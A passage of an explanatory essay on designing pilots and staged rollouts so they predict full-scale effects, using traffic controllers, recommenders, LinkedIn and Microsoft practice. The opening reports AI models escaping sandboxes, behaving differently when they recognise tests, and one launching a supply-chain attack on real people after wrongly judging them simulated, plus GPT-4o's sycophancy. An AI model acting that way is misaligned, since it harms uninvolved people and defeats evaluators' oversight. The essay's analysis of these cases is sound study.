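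This uncertainty makes apparent progress harder to interpret. Gangwar reports that Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, in about 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. Better training could explain the drop, but so could a greater ability to recognize the scenarios as tests. After an incident with Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

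In that incident, the model made the opposite mistake and treated reality as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

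Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation, since it may suspect the same when dealing with real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a simulation. An experiment with ordinary users largely avoids this problem because their requests are real, which is one reason to keep that stage even as offline tests improve.

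### Learning from public release

OpenAI uses the GPT-4o case to argue that it has to learn some things from public use. Its tests and experts had missed the problem, and it says real-world use helps it find subtle faults such as changes in tone. Users also do things developers don't expect. The episode helped OpenAI recognize how many people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice, which hadn't been a main focus of its safety work.

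Delay also has drawbacks. In its GPT-5.6 announcement, OpenAI argued that government limits on access shouldn't become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. This objection is weaker when the first partners are defenders, as they were for Mythos Preview, because they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

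The main argument against learning from a model's failures after public release is that those failures can harm other people. ChatGPT's users didn't volunteer to test a sycophantic model. OpenAI could restore the old version in a day, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the new version's advice. A rollback would achieve even less with a model that finds software flaws, because an attacker could keep using the flaws after losing access to the model.

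Public release also reveals only the problems that people notice or the developer measures. Many users found GPT-4o's flattery irritating. Subtler flattery that pleased almost everyone might have earned better ratings and few complaints, however long it remained in use.

A gradual release works only if people have time to learn from each stage before deciding whether to proceed. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before launch, while models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

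The argument for releasing a model publicly to learn about its faults is strongest when the faults are common and easy to reverse, like clumsy tone or overcautious filters, and weakest when the model's abilities could help someone do lasting damage. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos roughly follows this distinction, but it depends on Fable's safeguards withstanding determined attackers, who are mostly absent until the model is public.

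## How can pilots and rollouts be designed to predict better?

Each cause of failure needs its own pilot design, and every design has drawbacks. Making a pilot larger would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, and it doesn't stop guests from switching between listings or give a signal controller the twelfth entrance to a city.

| Cause of failure | Design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and selection | Typical sites, ordinary staff, fresh data | A more expensive trial with less flattering results |
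| Effects between units | Whole clusters treated at once | Fewer independent comparisons |
| Effects between units | Whole system switched on and off | Misses slow changes |
| Shared training data | Separate data for each algorithm | Each algorithm learns from less |
| Slow adaptation | Long-term holdout groups | Some people go without the new system for months |
| Control over more variables | Full control in one isolated place | One place, which may be unusual |
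| Rare failures | Forecasts from near misses | Relies on a pattern continuing beyond the test |

### Three ways for an experiment to be large

The economists Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017), in *Experimentation at Scale*, distinguish three ways an experiment can be large. Its sample can represent a large population. The organization running the programme can deliver it on a large scale. Researchers can also randomize large units, such as villages instead of households, so that the results include effects on neighbours, prices and wages.

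An experiment with a large sample can still be small in another sense. Opower's early trials and Airbnb's ordinary test both had very large samples, but the Opower trials ran at unusual sites and the Airbnb test randomized single listings.

For an optimizer, a fourth sense is how much of the system it controls at once. A city could choose 60 typical junctions at random and have its own engineers run them, yet never let the controller coordinate a whole district.

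### Ordinary conditions

Many pilots first test an idea under the best possible conditions. Al-Ubaydli and List argue in Issues in Science and Technology that the first experiment should also include the conditions expected at scale, an approach they call "option C". When List and colleagues started a preschool in Chicago, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally work in such a district, because thousands of schools couldn't all hire exceptional ones. Several of the teachers were outstanding, so the researchers could also see how the curriculum worked under good conditions.

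Opower and Honeywell made a smart thermostat with energy-saving settings that were supposed to lower customers' bills. Most customers undid the settings, and the savings didn't happen. A trial that let people choose their own settings could have revealed this before the launch.

*A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), suggests that researchers first define how the programme would recruit staff at scale, then pick the pilot's staff at random from a list of everyone acceptable under those rules. The guide recommends choosing sites at random too. In one African country, a pilot could run in only one district, so IPA and the ministry used national data to find areas whose schools closely matched the national average.

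A realistic trial costs more and may produce a less impressive result. Al-Ubaydli and List also warn that expensive trials favour famous institutions, because officials can cite the institution's reputation to defend their choice if the trial fails.

### Treating whole districts

If junctions affect their neighbours, the city can equip whole blocks of junctions and compare them with blocks on the old timetables. Larger blocks contain more of the interference but leave fewer blocks to compare. On a large square street grid, each junction has four neighbours. In a block of 5 by 5 junctions, 80 percent of those neighbours are in the same block on average, and in a block of 10 by 10, 90 percent are.

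The city's 600 junctions would make 24 of the smaller blocks but only six of the larger ones. There are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six, so even if the controller had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three treated blocks were the three with the least delay.

Cluster designs can also measure the interference itself. IPA describes a two-stage version, in which researchers randomly choose some towns for a programme and then randomly choose only some of the eligible people in those towns. Imagine a job-training programme with these results:

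- 60 percent of trainees find work.
- 46 percent of untrained people in the same towns find work.
- 50 percent of people in towns without the programme find work.

Comparing trainees with their untrained neighbours shows a gain of 14 points. Comparing both groups with towns that didn't have the programme shows that trainees gained 10 points and their neighbours lost 4. If the programme trained half of the eligible people, employment among all eligible people rose by only 3 points. Including the comparison towns requires a larger sample and costs more. Researchers can also vary the share of people trained from town to town, including some towns where they train everyone, to see how the overall gain changes with that share.

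### Switching the whole system on and off

Some systems have no natural clusters, because everything in a city affects everything else. A company can then treat the city as a single unit and repeatedly switch the new system on and off for everyone, a design called a switchback. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new fare algorithm. If only some drivers had the new fares, their behaviour could change conditions for the rest, so the company can randomly choose the old or new algorithm for the whole city every hour or two for two weeks.

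The problem is that the effects of one period carry over into the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) compares a greedy rule that always sends the nearest driver with an optimized rule that keeps drivers where passengers will soon need them. Just after a switch to the greedy rule, drivers are still in good positions, so the greedy rule looks better than it is. After the opposite switch, the optimized rule starts with badly placed drivers and looks worse than it is.

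Suppose the optimized rule would eventually save each passenger 60 seconds of waiting. After every switch between rules, waiting times move gradually towards their new level, closing 63 percent of the remaining gap each half hour. If the company alternated the rules every hour, it would measure a saving of only 14 seconds. With six-hour blocks, it would measure 50 seconds, or almost the full 60 if it also ignored the first two hours of each block.

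The ignored hours are called a burn-in period. Hu and Wager prove that halving the error of a standard switchback requires an experiment at least about eight times as long without burn-in periods, but only a little more than four times as long with well-chosen ones.

A switchback's precision depends on the number of periods. Two weeks contain only 56 six-hour blocks, however many trips people take. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) studies experiments with several units, each with its own random schedule. Ten cities run this way would supply 560 blocks in the same two weeks, if the cities didn't affect one another.

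Switchbacks can't measure changes that build up over months. Hu and Wager's theory assumes that the influence of a system's past gradually fades, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist. For example, a commuter who buys a car because traffic-light timing has improved won't sell it when the experiment switches back to the old timing a few hours later. The results also apply only to conditions like those during the experiment, so a trial in December may not predict what happens in July.

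A company that can randomize only individual passengers can try to model the market instead. *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data* (2026) does this for a citywide experiment with passenger subsidies, estimating how the subsidy changes supply and demand and how those changes affect current and later trips. This avoids switching the subsidy on and off for the whole city, but any error in the market model carries over into the forecast.

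### Separate training data

When two recommenders share training data, one remedy is to train each only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues point out that both may then perform worse because they have less data, and that performance may drop more for one than for the other.

For example, a new algorithm might score 2 points higher than the old one when each has all the users' data. Suppose each tenfold cut in data lowers the new algorithm's score by 3 points and the old one's by 1. With a tenth of the data each, the two would tie. With a hundredth, the new algorithm would trail by 2 points, and the company would reject the better system.

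The comparison is even less fair if the new algorithm learns from 1 percent of users and the old one from 99 percent. A company can correct this by dividing users into three groups: 1 percent for the new algorithm, 1 percent for a separately trained copy of the old one, and 98 percent outside the comparison. That gives both algorithms equal amounts of data but doesn't show how they would perform with more. The company can also put people with similar tastes in the same group, so that each algorithm learns mostly from its own users without losing as much useful data.

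*BAFF* (2026) describes a way to measure the bias from shared data in automated auctions for online advertising space. One reference model first handles all the traffic for two days, which clears other models' data from its training set. Several models then generate mixed data for two more days. In the last three days, the researchers split the traffic into five equal shares to compare models at the same time. They kept these periods short to limit business risk, because the protocol gives a model its share of traffic however badly it performs. With only two days of clean data, the method can detect fast effects of sharing but not slow ones.

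### Holding some people back

A holdout group keeps the old system for weeks or months after nearly everyone else has switched to the new one. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's holdouts, which include about 5 percent of users and usually last more than a month. It recommends them when people may take time to discover a feature, when the feature's early effect fades slowly, or when the company plans to include a large gain in its financial forecasts. It also reports that teams learn nothing from most long holdouts, so teams should decide what they want to learn before starting one.

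A 5 percent holdout gives a less precise comparison than an even split. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users with the new system, so it is about five times as large at q = 0.95 as at q = 0.5.

Holdouts reveal slow changes in individual behaviour, but they don't remove interference. On the travel website, the illusory 20 percent gain would still appear even when 95 percent of listings had the new ranking. Holding back whole regions would avoid most of this problem, although people there would wait longer for any improvement.

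### Full control in one place

None of these designs gives an optimizer more options unless the city adds some. The closest small-scale test of full deployment would be to give the controller every junction in one isolated place, such as a suburb across a river with its own shops and schools. The controller could then hold traffic at every entrance, and residents would pass enough of its signals to reconsider how they travel. Engineers could observe both the controller's strategy and how people respond to it.

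One suburb is a single observation, however many cars pass through it. Comparing it with a similar suburb on the old timetables would help rule out causes such as weather and fuel prices, but the two would never be identical. An isolated suburb makes the optimizer's effects easier to measure, but it is unlike the city centre, where most traffic comes from elsewhere. A trial with 40 junctions also can't reveal a strategy that needs 600. The suburb's residents bear all the risk, so the city should keep firm limits, such as minimum crossing times, even when testing full control.

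### Extrapolating from a growing rollout

A rollout in steps provides measurements at several rollout shares, and a curve fitted to them can forecast the outcome at full rollout. Cortez and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn extending a change to 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 percent of users over five days. The method doesn't require knowing who affects whom, but the users who get the change at each step must be chosen at random.

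Measurements at several rollout shares can predict the full-scale outcome because random assignment makes the average outcome a polynomial in the rollout share p. An effect on someone's outcome that requires one particular person to have the new system occurs with probability p, and one that requires two particular people to have it occurs with probability p². If no effect depends on more than β people at once, the polynomial has degree at most β, so measurements at β + 1 different values of p are enough to determine it.

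Suppose higher outcomes are better and the true curve is:

Y(p) = 10 + 2p − 3p²

The average starts at 10, rises to 10.17 when a tenth of users have the new system, peaks when a third have it, returns to 10 at two-thirds and ends at 9. Extrapolating in a straight line from the first tenth predicts a gain of 1.7 at full deployment, where the actual result is a loss of 1.

A third measurement at p = 0.2 gives 10.28 and reveals the bend. The quadratic curve through the three points forecasts:

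Y(1) − Y(0) = 35 × Y(0) − 80 × Y(0.1) + 45 × Y(0.2) = −1

The forecast is exactly right, but the formula multiplies measurement errors by 35, 80 and 45. If the reading at 10 percent is too high by 0.02, the forecast is too low by 1.6. If all three readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 2.0 and would show a gain instead of a loss about three times in ten.

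| Curve | Rollout shares measured | Forecast without noise | Standard deviation with noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 0.1 | +1.7 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Quadratic | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cubic | 0, 0.067, 0.133, 0.2 | −1.0 | 36 |

The straight line is the most misleading of these, because its small error makes a wrong answer look precise. Measuring up to half of the users instead of 20 percent cuts the quadratic's error to a tenth. The company would need about 90 times as much data to get the same accuracy without going beyond 20 percent. Cortez and colleagues show that the variance grows roughly in proportion to (β/p)^(2β), where p is now the largest share measured, so more complicated curves quickly become useless in a small rollout. When β is unknown, they recommend erring on the low side, which risks fitting too simple a curve.

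The same measurements can also reveal interference. If units don't affect one another and nothing else changes, the average among untreated users stays the same as the rollout grows. The measurements also show whether the overall average is falling, which Li and colleagues propose as a warning sign.

### Concentrating the rollout

A company that can't risk giving the system to half of its users can concentrate the rollout in part of its population. In *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024) select part of the population first, then carry out a fuller rollout within it. With a limit of 20 percent of all users, a company could select 40 percent and give the system to half of them. It would measure outcomes at shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 within the selected group, then scale up the result. In the example, this cuts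 the standard deviation from 2.0 to about 0.5.

How the company selects users can seriously bias the estimate. If it selects individuals at random, only 40 percent of each selected person's contacts will also be in the group. The estimate then includes only 40 percent of the harm from pairs of users and averages 2 − 0.4 × 3 = +0.8, a gain, when the true effect is a loss of 1. If the company instead selects whole clusters, and 90 percent of the harm comes from pairs in the same cluster, the estimate averages −0.82.

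Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that clusters keeping connected people together often contain similar people, so the result depends more on which clusters the company happens to select. In their simulations, the two-stage design still improved on the original when β was large, even without information about the network.

### Shifts that no curve predicts

All these forecasts assume that behaviour beyond the largest measured share follows the same curve as before. A second system's average could match the example's exactly up to p = 0.5 and then drop by 5 because the optimizer adopts a new strategy. Even perfect data up to that point and unlimited computing power couldn't distinguish the two systems.

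The controller that can block the city centre only by holding traffic at all twelve entrances is such a case. The blockage depends on an interaction among twelve junctions, so the curve needs a term in p¹². If the rollout includes each junction with probability 0.5, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including all twelve. Even at 0.9, the chance is only 28 percent. Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of low-order interactions generally rules out effects that begin only above a threshold.

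*Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) explains that an experiment reveals the outcome of only one of exponentially many possible treatment patterns, so nobody can estimate the effects of the others without assumptions about interference. Some newer methods assume less about the shape of the curve and study how outcomes change during the experiment. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) applies this approach to messages that encourage people to vote. The method overestimated the effect of a purely factual message, because that effect was small compared with the trend over time. It did better with a stronger message that also showed what a person's peers had done. It also requires the pattern of interference to stay the same as more people receive the treatment.

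A forecast of a shift must therefore come from knowledge of the optimizer and what it can do. Engineers can search for harmful strategies in a simulator, or set firm limits that prevent the optimizer from adopting them.

### Widening the range of actions

Software companies usually release a new feature to some users before others. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases a feature to successively larger groups, called rings, and runs a randomized experiment within each one. The experiments let the company separate the feature's effect from that of a holiday or another update.

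| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature; no serious fault |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No serious fault or drop in product use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | Direct benefit; no harm to other measures |
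| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | A benefit worth any losses |

The early rings are for finding large problems because they have too few users to reveal small ones. Detecting a 1 percent change takes 100 times as many users as detecting a 10 percent change.

Microsoft's *safe deployment practices* still recommends rings, which release software to broader audiences as it is shown to work in production. This suits a feature that does the same thing for everyone. An optimizer also needs stages that limit what it can do, and the rollout should widen those limits separately from the number of users or places. The EU's rule for trading algorithms already does part of this by limiting order sizes as well as the number of markets.

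At the junction with 60 seconds of green, the engineers could let the controller take 5 seconds from pedestrians at first, then 10, 15 and 20, without adding any junctions. True value would rise from 13.22 under the old timetable to 13.37 at 5 seconds and 13.42 at 10, then fall to 13.36 at 15 and 13.16 at 20. The proxy, which counts only drivers, would rise at every step. If the engineers also measured pedestrians' waits, they could detect the decline and return to 10 seconds. Even if noise hid the decline until the 20-second step, residents would be only about 0.5 percent worse off than under the old timetable, compared with 17 percent if the controller took all 30 seconds.

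Changing one dimension at a time also helps engineers find the cause of a problem. If they add 50 junctions and remove the limit on green times in the same week, and traffic gets worse, they can't tell which change caused it. But some of the optimizer's strategies work only with both many junctions and wide limits, so a system that passed each test separately could still fail when the two changes are combined. The first stage that combines them deserves as much caution as a new pilot.

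### How long to hold a stage

Xu and colleagues found that LinkedIn's teams spent about six days on each rollout step, whether it covered 5 percent of users or 50. They recommend moving quickly through the small steps, which are meant to catch serious harm, and then spending at least a week at 50 percent, where the comparison is most precise.

They argue that keeping a change at a small share of users for longer isn't necessarily safer. Suppose the change reduces revenue by 1 percent. Two weeks at 10 percent of users costs as much as 1.4 days at full deployment, but the loss is too small to detect. Two days at 50 percent costs as much as one day at full deployment and can reveal the loss.

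A week is too short when people adapt slowly. If half of the eventual change takes 60 days, as in the earlier advertising example, about 8 percent of it appears within a week, about 29 percent within a month, and 90 percent within about 200 days. The wait may have to restart at each stage, since some people respond only when the system covers most of their journeys or loan applications. The city can move quickly while it checks for faulty detectors, but it should wait much longer at the first stage large enough to change people's commutes.

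LinkedIn's evidence for faster rollouts has the same gap. Xu and colleagues applied their automatic rules to data from 484 past experiments and estimated that the experiments would have reached 50 percent in about half the time. But they simulated the smaller steps with data collected at 50 percent. This shows that the rules can save time when a change has the same effect at every rollout percentage, but not that they would detect an effect that grows with the rollout.

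### Measuring people outside the objective

The evaluation has to include people the optimizer's score omits, such as pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers just outside the pilot area. In studies of a programme that gives very poor households an asset, temporary support and coaching, researchers also measured other people's wages and the livestock prices they faced. IPA reports that they found no negative effects.

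An average may hide a change's effects on some users. In 2017, Microsoft tested a version of Word for Android that opened documents in a view designed for small screens. Most volunteers who commented liked it because it made editing easier. But Xia and colleagues report that engagement rose only among the roughly 30 percent of users who created or edited documents, and fell among those who only read them. The number of people leaving the default view within five seconds also rose by 13 percent. The team redesigned the feature and made the new view the default only for documents that a person had last closed in it.

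### Stopping rules

Teams should write down what would stop a rollout before they see any results, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to ignore a bad number. The rule should specify the measure, the threshold, the length of the test and what happens if the measure crosses the threshold. Microsoft's system can shut down a rollout automatically when a feature causes extreme harm. Xia and colleagues examined Office rollouts and found that 35 percent of those in the first two rings significantly changed a "guardrail" measure, such as the crash rate. In 79 percent of these cases, the change was detectable within three days. Both figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show how many rollouts were harmful.

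LinkedIn's rule for moving to a larger share starts with an estimate of risk:

risk = relative change in a measure × share of users affected × next rollout share

If a feature reduces a measure by 4 percent among the half of users it affects, the risk is 0.5 percent at a rollout share of 25 percent and 1 percent at a share of 50 percent. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the company could expand the rollout to 25 percent but not to 50. The full rule sets minimum values for the share of users affected and the rollout share, so that severe harm to a few people still counts. But the rule assumes that the 4 percent change stays constant as the rollout grows. A team that expects interference should allow for a larger change at the next step.

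Checking results every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team checks ten times and uses the usual 5 percent threshold each time, a harmless change has about a 19 percent chance of triggering at least one. LinkedIn uses a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks. Its settings limit the chance of wrongly stopping a safe change to 1 percent and the chance of wrongly expanding a risky one to 20 percent. If the evidence is still unclear after a week, the system recommends expanding.

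That balance may suit a website that can quickly withdraw a bad feature. For traffic signals or an AI agent with access to other people's computers, wrongly expanding a dangerous system is usually much worse than a delay, so the rule should keep the system at its current stage when the evidence is unclear. The rule should also respond to unfamiliar actions as well as bad outcomes. If the controller holds a side street on red longer than it ever did in the pilot, engineers can pause the rollout before delays or complaints accumulate.

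### What a rollback leaves behind

A stopping rule protects people only if stopping undoes the harm or at least prevents more of it. Cortez and colleagues note that some treatments can't be "taken back", such as medicines with irreversible effects or advertisements people have already seen. LinkedIn's team worries about users who leave permanently after a bad experience, and OpenAI's rollback couldn't undo decisions that GPT-4o had influenced.

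A rollback may not restore the old system. If the old recommender kept training on data collected while its replacement was running, it will make different recommendations than before. To prevent this, the company would need to keep a copy of the old model and its training data. A trading firm that switches off its algorithm still has to sell any large position the algorithm bought.

Before each stage, the team should list the effects that a rollback would not undo, and require stronger evidence to proceed if those effects are serious. It should also practise the rollback while the system is small, with the data and customer orders that would be present in a real emergency. Such a rehearsal could have exposed the flaw in Knight Capital's rollback.
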